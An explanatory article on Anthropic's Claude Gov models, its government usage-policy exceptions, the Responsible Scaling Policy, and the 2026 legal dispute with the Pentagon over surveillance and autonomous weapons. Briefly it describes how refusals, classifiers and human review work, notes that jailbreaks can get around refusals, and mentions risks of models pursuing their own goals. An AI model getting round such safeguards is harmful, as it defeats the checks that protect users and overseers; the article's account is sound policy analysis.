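# Anthropic's Claude Gov models and its usage-policy exceptions for government agencies

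## Background: the rules on public Claude models and the government's secure networks

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company whose main product is Claude, a large language model. Claude learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to answer questions, analyze documents and write code. With access to software tools, it can also carry out tasks on its own. Most customers use Claude under Anthropic's public Usage Policy, which lists what they may not do with it. In June 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had written contractual exceptions to this policy for selected US government agencies. A year later, Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced a set of custom models for agencies that do classified work.

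Much of the public evidence about these arrangements comes from a lawsuit. Early in 2026 the Department of War (the name the US Department of Defense has used since September 2025; "the Pentagon" for short) fell out with Anthropic over the company's refusal to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Two 2026 rulings by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* in March and *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* in August, contain the fullest public account of how Claude's protections work. The judge relied mainly on sworn declarations from Anthropic's own staff. The government's lawyers had a chance to contest these facts and did not, and in August the court treated them as undisputed.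 This gives the account some support, though less than an outside check would.

### The protections on the public models

A language model can give answers its developers never intended or repeat mistakes from its training data, and the risk grows when it acts with little human supervision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed three layers of protection on the publicly available Claude: alignment training, real-time safeguards and the Usage Policy. Anthropic sets all three, but they are enforced in very different ways.

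Before customers use Claude, Anthropic gives it alignment training, which trains it to follow human values and intentions more reliably. One result is that Claude refuses some requests. Nobody has to enforce these refusals at the moment of use, because the tendency to refuse is in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Every copy of the model therefore has it, including copies on networks that Anthropic cannot reach. Users can sometimes get around it with cleverly worded prompts (jailbreaks), and removing it on purpose generally takes further training.

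Real-time safeguards are separate from the model and work while people use it. In March the court described them as able to detect and stop harmful activity. The August order is worded more carefully, stating that they detect such activity and "in some instances may intervene". Plans Anthropic published in October 2024 indicate how such safeguards could work. Real-time classifiers, themselves models, would screen both the user's input and Claude's output, updating a score as the answer appears. Slower checks would follow, perhaps with a cheap model flagging suspicious material for a stronger one to examine, and human reviewers would judge the hard cases. Anthropic decides what counts as harmful and runs the system. This requires traffic to pass through the filters, and the slower checks also require someone to have access to the results.

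Anthropic writes the Usage Policy, and customers agree to follow it, which includes avoiding uses for which the company thinks Claude is not ready. Written terms cannot block a prompt, so Anthropic backs the policy with automated detection on its public services. Where the company cannot see what a customer is doing, compliance depends on the customer and on whatever remedies the contract provides. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the Pentagon's version of the policy to be "a purely contractual limit" of this kind.

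An agency that uses the commercial Claude model is subject to its standard safeguards. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. According to the August order, Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. A contractual exception alone would not have been enough, because it changes what a customer may ask but not how the model responds.

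### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's second set of rules is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a framework for testing models for catastrophic risks and matching safeguards to the results. The RSP is voluntary, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it released the third version. The company has revised it repeatedly since September 2023. Version 1.0 was in force at the time of the June 2024 contractual exceptions. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025, and version 2.0 applied until the last day of that month. By the public announcement in June, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force.

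Under version 2.2, Anthropic first checks whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it tested in full. A model counts as notably more capable if it has four times the "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. A model that meets neither condition needs no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decides otherwise. If a model meets either condition, staff work out how someone could use it to cause a catastrophe, test whether it has the necessary skills, and try to draw out abilities that a casual test would miss. They then forecast how much the results might improve before the next round of testing.

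Staff compare the findings with Capability Thresholds. One is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is safely below a threshold, it must act as though the model has crossed it.

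The outcome determines which AI Safety Level (ASL) applies. An ASL is a tier of required safeguards, with a deployment standard against misuse of the model and a security standard against theft of its weights. ASL-2 was the baseline for all of Anthropic's models when version 2.2 took effect. It includes harmlessness training, automated detection, enforcement of the Usage Policy, a published model card, and security that can probably thwart most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 is for models that might give the weapons help just described. Its deployment standard must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and its security standard must withstand thieves without a state's resources. The researcher threshold triggers only the ASL-3 security standard, plus a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had not yet worked out ASL-4, but expected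 its security standard to protect the weights from state-level adversaries.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Before going ahead, they share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that has a role in choosing directors. Anthropic also committed to publishing key materials on each model's evaluation and deployment, with sensitive information removed. Much of this appears in the system card, a document released with each new model that describes its tests and safeguards.

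Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, changed the nature of the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not unconditionally commit the company to following those recommendations alone. ASLs now describe only the safeguards on existing models. For future models, Anthropic no longer sets fixed lists of controls and instead argues its case in risk reports, which are due every three to six months and cover all publicly deployed models. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, the chapter on misaligned models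 in high-stakes settings alone takes up more than sixty pages.

The RSP addresses catastrophic risks, meaning harms as severe as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. The Usage Policy governs what customers may do with the product, and it covers plenty of conduct that is bad but not catastrophic, such as fraud. If an agency wants Claude to sift foreign intelligence, the Usage Policy and any contractual exception determine whether it may. The RSP covers whether the same model could help somebody build a biological weapon and, if so, what safeguards it needs. An exception to the Usage Policy is therefore not automatically an exception to the RSP.

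The separation is not complete, however. Enforcement of the Usage Policy is itself one of the ASL-2 deployment measures, so a customer whose activity Anthropic cannot observe raises a question under both documents. The Responsible Scaling Officer also has to review major contracts for consistency with the RSP. And Anthropic itself tied the two together in June 2024, when it limited the contractual exceptions to models at ASL-2. (The term then applied to models as well as to safeguards.)

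### Unclassified and classified networks

Federal agencies may put sensitive information only on computer systems that the government has approved for it, and there are several grades of approval. For unclassified cloud work, the main approval scheme is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), whose strictest grade is High. The Pentagon has its own scale, called Impact Levels. Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which law or policy protects even though it isn't secret. Level 6 covers classified data up to Secret, the level below Top Secret (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Top Secret work requires separate systems.

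In June 2025 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, and the Pentagon authorized Claude for FedRAMP High and for Impact Levels 4 and 5. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described these as the highest cloud security certifications for unclassified and controlled unclassified information. They cover the security of the hosting, not the model's behavior. Anthropic's product for this kind of work is Claude for Government, which is distinct from Claude Gov, though the court may have confused the two. Both of the court's orders describe an August 2025 agreement to deliver "Claude Gov" to all three branches of government, but the court probably meant Claude for Government, because Anthropic had announced two months earlier that only users in classified environments could have Claude Gov.

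Less is on record about the classified side. The court wrote in March that Claude Gov can analyze documents marked "Top Secret", and that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. A facility clearance allows a company to support classified projects, but it does not show which network a model runs on. Anthropic did not name any accreditation at the Top Secret level in its announcements of June 2024, June 2025 and July 2025.

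### The Amazon and Palantir routes

Claude reached these networks through other companies, starting with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. In June 2024, Anthropic made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available in AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for government work, and in the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community, a software catalog for the intelligence agencies.

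The second route opened that November through Palantir, a data-analysis company with many defense and intelligence customers. According to the companies' release, Business Wire's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*, agencies work in Palantir's AI platform, which reaches Claude through Amazon SageMaker, a service for running machine-learning models. Palantir hosts the system in an environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation, supported by AWS. The accreditation belonged to Palantir and Amazon, and Claude was used under it. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) quoted the companies on the intended uses, mainly processing large amounts of data, spotting patterns and reviewing documents.

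According to the March order, intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024. Some use probably began earlier, because when Anthropic announced its Pentagon agreement in July 2025, its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said the company's first federal deployments had been in national security more than a year before. According to the same announcement, Claude was on classified networks through Palantir, and Claude Gov was on AWS infrastructure.

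These intermediaries also affect how the Usage Policy applies. The Pentagon used Claude Gov through partner platforms, and according to the August order, the platform partners were the parties that had agreed to the usage terms for Pentagon work as of January 2026. Anthropic's rules therefore applied to the military through agreements with other companies, and the model ran on infrastructure that Anthropic did not operate.

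### Chronology

The litigation ran in two courts because the Pentagon had invoked two statutes. The district court in California ruled for Anthropic. But the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full appeals court would likely rehear the case.

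- June 2024: Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon's government services and discloses the contractual exceptions.
- November 2024: Claude becomes available in Palantir's Impact Level 6 environment.
- March 2025: The Pentagon begins using Claude Gov.
- June 2025: Anthropic announces Claude Gov; Claude receives FedRAMP High authorization.
- July 2025: The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
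- February 24, 2026: RSP version 3.0 takes effect; the Pentagon sets a deadline for accepting "all lawful uses".
- February 27, 2026: President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- March 26, 2026: The California court grants Anthropic a preliminary injunction.
- August 27, 2026: The same court grants Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims.
- September 25, 2026: The Washington court upholds a parallel designation; Anthropic seeks a rehearing on October 13.

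## How government contracts change the Usage Policy

### The June 2024 exceptions

Anthropic disclosed the exceptions in one short passage of a post about the arrival of Claude in Amazon's government services. It wrote that it had crafted exceptions to its general Usage Policy for "carefully selected government agencies". It did not name the agencies, say how many there were or explain how it had selected them. The passage does not restrict the exceptions to American agencies, although the rest of the post is mainly about American ones.

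The exceptions allowed only foreign intelligence analysis, and only where the law authorized it. Anthropic gave three examples: combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activities early enough for diplomats to prevent them. In each example, the analyst is trying to detect harm that someone else is planning, but foreign intelligence analysis is a much wider category that also includes working out where a foreign general sleeps.

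All the other restrictions in the general policy stayed in place. Anthropic named those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Besides setting the ASL-2 limit, it promised to evaluate its government partnerships regularly.

Anthropic's help center has an article on the same exceptions, with slightly different wording, that lists domestic surveillance among the uses that remain banned. This formally changes little, because the June 2024 post had already kept every other restriction and the public policy forbade tracking people without their consent. However, the public ban applies to people anywhere in the world. Naming only domestic surveillance suggests that Anthropic is more relaxed about surveillance abroad, or at least about analyzing its results. Allowing foreign intelligence analysis almost requires this, because foreign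 intelligence consists largely of communications collected without consent.

The article also begins its description with "For example" and says only that Anthropic "may allow" foreign intelligence analysis, whereas the June 2024 post described what a particular set of contracts did allow. The listed bans could therefore be read as applying to every government customer, or only to the example, in which case another contract could drop some of them. Anthropic's later terms for the Pentagon fit the second reading better.

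### The tailoring clause

A sentence near the top of the public policy allows Anthropic to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions to "that customer's public mission and legal authorities". The contract's restrictions and the applicable safeguards must be adequate, "in Anthropic's judgment", to mitigate the harms the policy addresses.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from September 15, 2023, does not contain this clause, but its *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 6, 2024, does. Anthropic may have added the clause when it renamed the policy between those dates, in a revision it summarized in *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*. The clause was in force by the month in which Anthropic disclosed the exceptions.

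The wording has not changed since. ConductAtlas (2026), an outside archive of company policies, captured the clause on March 6, 2026, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same sentence is in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which took effect on November 12.

The clause's first condition is that the customer must be governmental. It need not be American or work in national security, so a health ministry could qualify. The clause refers to contracts *with* such customers, but as of January 2026 it was the platform partners that had agreed to the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic therefore seems to think the clause also covers contracts made on a government customer's behalf, unless it relied on some other authority.

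The terms must also suit the agency's public mission, which makes it hard to justify one waiver for the whole government. A tax office's mission, for instance, doesn't call for reading foreign military signals. The condition excludes much less for the Pentagon, because its mission includes fighting wars.

An agency's legal authorities are the powers that the law gives it. The law may let an intelligence service collect information abroad that it could not collect at home, and a contract that fits the service's authorities should reflect that difference. Anthropic can still forbid uses that the law allows, which it could not do under the "all lawful uses" wording that the Pentagon later sought.

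The adequacy condition is the loosest. The policy does not define "applicable safeguards", which might mean Anthropic's filters, the model's training or the agency's own oversight, and it sets no limit on the remaining risk. When a deployment has weaker technical safeguards, as the Pentagon's does, preventing harm depends more on the contract.

Anthropic alone judges whether all this is adequate. The policy provides for no outside reviewer or published test, and it does not require the company to announce a contract or its terms. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since intelligence agencies will not let a supplier publish everything they do, and companies normally decide what to sell and on what terms. But outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic judged the risks carefully or reached the conclusion that suited it.

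The clause also doesn't list any bans that a contract can never lift. The four bans Anthropic named in June 2024 applied only to the contracts it had at the time. Anthropic could therefore give the Pentagon much wider permissions without changing the public clause.

Meanwhile, the public bans grew more detailed. The 2024 policy covered hacking in a few lines on unauthorized access and malware. In 2025 Anthropic added a separate section on attacks against computers and networks, and the current version also covers botnets and hidden implants in firmware. On weapons, the 2024 text banned producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing them. It did not mention *using* them, although the June 2024 post listed use among the remaining bans. The current text addresses use by banning software for targeting, fire control and engagement. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes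 most of the latest changes as clarifications of existing rules. Even so, a government contract may need to address each addition to the public policy.

Agencies that buy Claude in the ordinary way get no such exceptions by default. The version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft binds them to the public Usage Policy. It also requires them to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their identity and their use of Claude.

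Even these terms give a federal agency some protection that a company might not get. Anthropic's revisions to the Usage Policy generally do not apply until the agency places its next order or buys additional services, although changes required by law apply at once. The agency can negotiate over any revision it considers material. Anthropic may suspend or terminate service for a breach to the extent federal contract law permits, but it must keep performing the contract while a formal dispute is pending.

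### No exception for law enforcement

The clause leaves Anthropic free to refuse an exception. In *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use*, Albergotti (2025) reported for the news site Semafor that the company had recently declined requests from contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies. Two senior Trump administration officials, speaking anonymously, said Anthropic would not make an exception for some tasks, including surveillance of US citizens. Its policy restricted how the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement could use Claude. This caused problems for some contractors because, according to the officials, Claude was in some cases the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work.

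The officials worried that Anthropic was enforcing its rules selectively, based on politics, and using vague terms so that it could interpret them broadly. One thought the company was passing moral judgment on how law enforcement agencies do their jobs. Albergotti added that the policy did not define "domestic surveillance", whereas OpenAI's policy prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implies that monitoring with legal authority is acceptable.

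Anthropic declined to comment to Semafor. A company representative told Gizmodo, in *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, that Anthropic had developed Claude Gov specifically for the intelligence community and that Claude was available for use across that community. This answers any suggestion that Anthropic would not work with security agencies, but it does not address the complaints about vagueness and selective enforcement.

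The complaint about vagueness had some merit. A month earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged in its *Usage policy update* (2025) that its exceptions for law enforcement sometimes made it hard to understand what was permitted. The 2024 policy banned all official law enforcement uses except back-office work, such as summarizing documents, and data analysis for finding missing persons and related purposes. Anthropic replaced this with new wording that took effect on September 15, the same week as the Semafor report. The company said the new wording did not change what was allowed.

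The complaint about politics is harder to support, at least for the rule itself. Anthropic's September 2023 policy, issued when Joe Biden was president, already banned law enforcement applications, with much the same exceptions. It also banned covert tracking. Anthropic could still have enforced the old rule unevenly, but the Semafor report gives no example of an agency or contractor that got better treatment.

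The FBI is a government customer with a public mission and legal authorities, so the clause would have allowed Anthropic to write an exception for it. Anthropic appears to have drawn the line between foreign intelligence and domestic policing, but the government is not organized that way. The FBI is both a police force and a member of the intelligence community, so one of its analysts might be allowed to use Claude on foreign intelligence while a colleague could not use it to follow a suspect.

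Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* is more explicit. It bans using Claude to make or suggest decisions to investigate, charge or arrest someone, and it lists monitoring in law enforcement investigations as a forbidden kind of tracking. Police may use Claude for legal research and analysis unless the work serves a banned purpose.

### From intelligence analysis to offensive cyber operations

A government addendum supplements the Usage Policy for Claude Gov. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in March 2026 that the addendum "eliminates some of the restrictions" on the civilian version. The text of the addendum does not appear to be public, and what outsiders know of it comes from Anthropic's filings and the court's two rulings. The rulings use different names. The August ruling refers to a "DoW-specific usage policy", which could be the addendum itself or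 a version written for the Pentagon. It is unknown whether the intelligence agencies outside the Pentagon work under the same terms.

The addendum seems to have been fairly strict at first. According to the March ruling, the terms in place since March 2025 had "imposed broad restrictions that would have prohibited" mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The words "would have" suggest that the early terms did not need to name these two uses, because wider bans already covered them. The public policy works the same way. The 2023, 2024 and late 2026 versions contain neither phrase, but all three ban tracking people without their consent and list battlefield management as a forbidden use.

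In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Anthropic planned to widen the permissions. National security customers then used Claude only for tasks like analyzing cyber threats. Under the plan, customers such as the Pentagon could also use Claude Gov to conduct cyber operations, with a human in the loop. Claude could make recommendations about foreign intelligence as well as analyze it. Agencies could produce military content, such as war-game scenarios and training materials, and could test possible future uses in closed environments, which Anthropic had previously restricted. The stated reason was that AI models had become more capable and reliable. Axios relied on one unnamed source for these details, and Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

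Court records later supported the most important part. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, by January 2026, the policy for Pentagon work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection". Allowing collection went further than the plan Axios had described, which concerned intelligence that agencies already held. The ruling does not explain what "certain" covers. Like most of the court's account, this description of the policy comes from Anthropic's own staff, and the company had an interest in appearing accommodating. But the Pentagon could easily have exposed a false statement about contract terms.

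Anthropic's public statements are consistent with this. On February 26, 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed operational planning and cyber operations among the ways the Pentagon and other national security agencies were using Claude. In a later statement, Anthropic repeated the list and described this work as support for "frontline warfighters". It said its only concerns had been fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

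Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the lawsuit on March 9, attributes only one permission to the addendum itself, the 2024 permission to analyze lawfully collected foreign intelligence. Paragraph 65 lists defense applications of Claude, including support for military operations and software engineering for offensive and defensive cyber operations, but it describes what Claude can do and does not quote any contract. Paragraph 71 states that Claude Gov is less prone to refuse requests involving classified documents, military operations or threat analysis, but refusals come from the model's training, not from contract terms. The August ruling is therefore better evidence that the terms allowed offensive cyber operations.

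The complaint also describes Claude as completing the cyber software projects "autonomously". This does not necessarily conflict with the plan to keep a human in the loop, because writing a tool is different from attacking a network with it. Whether the addendum requires a human in the loop is unknown.

Some of these wider permissions conflict with the bans that Anthropic had said would remain, most clearly the permission for offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had kept all the other restrictions in its general policy, which at the time forbade gaining unauthorized access to computer systems whatever the motive. That rule would cover an authorized American operation against a foreign network even if the operation did not count as "malicious" under the 2024 ban. The current version requires the system owner's authorization, which the target of a military hack is unlikely to give. Anthropic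 would also have had no need to plan an expansion if the 2024 terms had already allowed such operations. The company must have lifted its ban on such operations for the Pentagon by January 2026 and, if the Axios source was right, no earlier than October 2025.

Whether Anthropic has relaxed its rules on weapons is less clear. A model can support a military operation in ways that don't involve weapons, such as scheduling fuel deliveries or summarizing weather reports. But operational planning for frontline troops is hard to reconcile with a ban on battlefield management, so Anthropic probably relaxed at least that rule. No public document shows that it lifted the ban on designing weapons.

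There is no evidence on whether the existing contract kept the restrictions on disinformation and censorship. Anthropic spoke of only two exceptions and agreed to drop most other restrictions during the talks over "all lawful uses", but those talks had not produced an agreement when the Pentagon's deadline passed. Neither the offer nor the mention of two exceptions shows what the existing contract allowed. The August ruling states only that the January 2026 policy had fewer restrictions than the commercial one.

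The June 2024 post could still have been accurate when Anthropic published it, since the company had promised to keep evaluating its partnerships but had not promised to keep the terms unchanged. The help-center article is more of a problem because it was still online in its old form during the dispute with the Pentagon. People who consulted it would have read that the ban on malicious cyber operations remained, but not that a government contract permitted offensive cyber operations.

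### Four requests under three sets of terms

The table lists four requests that a US military or intelligence agency might make of Claude, assuming Anthropic has selected the agency for an exception. It shows whether each would likely be permitted under the current public policy, the June 2024 exceptions and the addendum as it stood in early 2026. It does not cover how a model would respond.

| Request | Public policy, November 2026 | June 2024 exceptions | Government addendum, early 2026 |
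|---|---|---|---|
| Summarize an intercepted foreign message | No | Yes, if legally authorized | Yes, if lawfully collected |
| Plan a military operation | No for an attack; some support work may be allowed | No for an attack | Apparently yes; exact limits unknown |
| Track a US resident without consent | No | No | No if part of mass surveillance; otherwise unknown |
| Design a munition | No | No | Unknown |

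The intercepted message is the simplest case. The public policy forbids tracking people through their communications without consent, and the current text also covers analyzing data collected earlier. That wording might not cover a single message, but in its complaint, Anthropic treats analyzing lawfully collected foreign intelligence as something civilian users may not do. A private security firm would therefore break the rules by asking Claude to summarize the message, although the same request would be routine for the agency.

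The public policy does not exclude armed forces as customers. Anthropic states that its prohibitions do not rule out any particular industry, so an army unit could probably use Claude to organize a relief convoy. Using Claude to plan an attack would violate the bans on battlefield management, targeting software and facilitating violence. The 2024 exceptions let an agency look for signs of somebody else's attack but not plan its own. The addendum evidently allowed operational planning, though not lethal autonomous warfare. How much of an attack Claude could plan under human direction is unknown.

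The public policy protects each individual from being tracked, and the 2024 exceptions did not change that. Descriptions of the later terms mention only *mass* surveillance of Americans. American law allows the government to monitor particular people inside the country, usually with a court's approval, and the addendum permits some intelligence collection. Whether an agency could therefore use Claude to track a single suspect in the US depends on wording that outsiders have not seen. It is also unclear who counts as an American, because Anthropic's complaint uses both "Americans" and "U.S. persons", and the second term normally includes permanent residents who are not citizens.

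The later terms are least clear about the munition request. Every version of the public policy since 2023 bans designing weapons, and Anthropic expressly kept that ban in June 2024. In September 2025, Albergotti reported that the company's policies still prohibited using its models to make weapons, despite its work with the Pentagon. Anthropic then widened the Pentagon's permissions, and neither the complaint nor the court's rulings state whether the ban survived.

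## The dispute over the two restrictions that remained

### From one platform to every deployment

By the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon could already use Claude for work that Anthropic forbade to the public. The two sides were then discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, officials told Anthropic that it must remove every remaining usage restriction, leaving the Pentagon, its contractors and their subcontractors free to put Claude to "all lawful uses".

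Later that year, according to Anthropic's complaint, the demand grew as talks about one platform expanded to cover every current and future deployment, and the Pentagon sent partial contract wording to match. Claude Gov was already running on classified networks under the government addendum, so Anthropic had to defend terms that had applied for months as well as negotiate new ones.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, traded arguments and draft clauses by email from December 4, 2025, to March 4, 2026. On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that gave the procurement office 180 days to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This probably left Michael with less room to bargain, because a special clause for Anthropic would now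 have departed from the secretary's written instruction, and other AI suppliers could have asked for the same.

The court found that Anthropic agreed in these talks to eliminate most of its restrictions. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, from February 27, describes an even broader offer, in which the company supported all lawful national security uses except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Taken literally, this offer would have ended the bans on weapons design, disinformation and censorship that Anthropic had kept in June 2024, wherever American law allowed the activity. The court did not quote the draft clauses, so they may have kept some smaller limits.

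### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved, mainly because of reliability. Language models sometimes produce confident false statements and can give different answers to the same prompt. Someone can catch such a mistake when Claude summarizes a report, but a fully autonomous weapon attacks without a human check. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and thought they might prove critical to national defense. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, but it had not accepted.

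The evidence for this argument is thin. The court recorded that Anthropic based its view on Claude's training and testing, but according to the complaint, Anthropic had never tested Claude for either use. Anthropic was arguing that nobody should trust a system to kill people until someone has shown that it works, not that Claude had failed at controlling weapons. That is a sensible rule for any dangerous machine, but it doesn't settle who should run the tests or judge the results. The Pentagon already evaluates each Claude model before approving it for operations, and could have argued that it should do both.

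Anthropic's main argument on surveillance was that a promise to obey the law offers less protection than it once did, because Congress wrote the surveillance laws before AI could analyze personal records on a large scale. Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record reveals little, and combining thousands of them into a picture of one person's life used to take an analyst a lot of work, which limited how often anyone did it. A capable model could do it automatically for the whole population. Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and so break existing laws by accident.

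Anthropic accepted that better models could eventually overcome its objection to autonomous weapons. But better models would make the surveillance problem worse, because they can assemble more data about more people. The objection to surveillance would go away only if the law changed or Anthropic changed its mind.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's main argument was that elected officials, not a private company, should decide what the military may do. Americans elect a president and a Congress, Congress passes the laws that limit the military, and courts enforce them. If a supplier can add its own limits, it decides part of what the armed forces may do, and voters cannot remove its managers. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". According to the March order, Michael told reporters that a company could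 not sell AI to the Department of War and then not let it do "Department of War things".

The restrictions also raised a practical worry, because phrases like "lethal autonomous warfare" have unclear boundaries. A missile-defense system, for instance, may have to fire before a person can react. Someone must decide whether a restriction covers a particular use, possibly in the middle of an operation. In a sworn declaration, Michael described a meeting on December 4 at which Anthropic's leaders indicated that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to a commander it would mean asking a supplier for permission during a battle. Anthropic denied wanting any such role and told the court that it had proposed contract language expressly disclaiming one. The judge found no evidence that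 the company had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

The Pentagon also said it did not want to do what the restrictions prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a February statement by its spokesman, Sean Parnell, that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic could fairly ask why the Pentagon would not put this in a contract. But a current lack of interest is a poor reason to give up an option for years, especially one that Amodei himself thought might become vital.

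The two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance." If all mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, "all lawful uses" already excludes it, and Anthropic's restriction would not have limited the Pentagon any further. But Amodei's example was the analysis of purchased records, which he believed to be legal. Parnell's assurance covers that practice only if the Pentagon counts it as mass surveillance, and neither man defined the term. Anthropic's case is strongest on this point because the company identified a specific activity that "all lawful uses" would permit. The Pentagon could still reasonably answer that closing gaps in surveillance law is a job for Congress.

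### Whether Anthropic had always banned both uses

Anthropic presented the two restrictions as long-standing. Amodei wrote that the two uses had never been included in the company's contracts with the Pentagon. In its complaint, Anthropic went further, claiming that its Usage Policy "by its terms" has always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight.

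The public versions of the policy from 2023, 2024 and late 2026 did not name these uses, so the claim is wrong if "by its terms" means that they did. The claim is largely right in effect, because the wider bans in those versions would rule out mass surveillance and most conceivable forms of autonomous warfare. Anthropic's sworn evidence in March was more careful, describing the Pentagon's terms only as broad restrictions that covered both uses. By August the court treated it as undisputed that those terms had always prohibited both.

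The two restrictions stood out because Anthropic was removing the wider rules around them. When a company drops a general ban, it must name whatever it still wants to forbid, and the named version is usually narrower. For instance, the surveillance restriction that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon protected only Americans, and only from mass surveillance. It is not known when Anthropic first wrote the two restrictions into the Pentagon's terms.

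The complaint also states that the Pentagon had previously agreed to the same conditions, although its platform partners, rather than the department itself, had accepted the usage terms. Even so, the Pentagon could hardly claim that the terms surprised it. Michael himself referred to the terms of service in Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon's prime contractor, and the judge found that the department appeared to have no objection to the usage policy before the dispute.

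### The ultimatum and the designations

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure. Then he gave Anthropic until the afternoon of Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires, to obtain Claude without the restrictions.

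Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He called the two threats contradictory, since one was based on Anthropic being a danger to security and the other on Claude being essential to it. The contradiction is only partial, because heavy dependence on a supplier is a reason to worry about that supplier. But an official who seriously feared sabotage would be unlikely to consider forcing the company to keep supplying the military.

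More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted his order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then posted that he was directing the designation and forbidding any company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Under questioning in March, the government's lawyer conceded that the ban on commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all".

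The formal designations did have legal effect. On March 4, Anthropic received two letters, both dated March 3. One relied on a defense procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The designation under the first statute barred Anthropic from supplying national security systems as a contractor or subcontractor. The Pentagon had never before applied that label to an American company. On March 5, its chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all department systems within 180 days.

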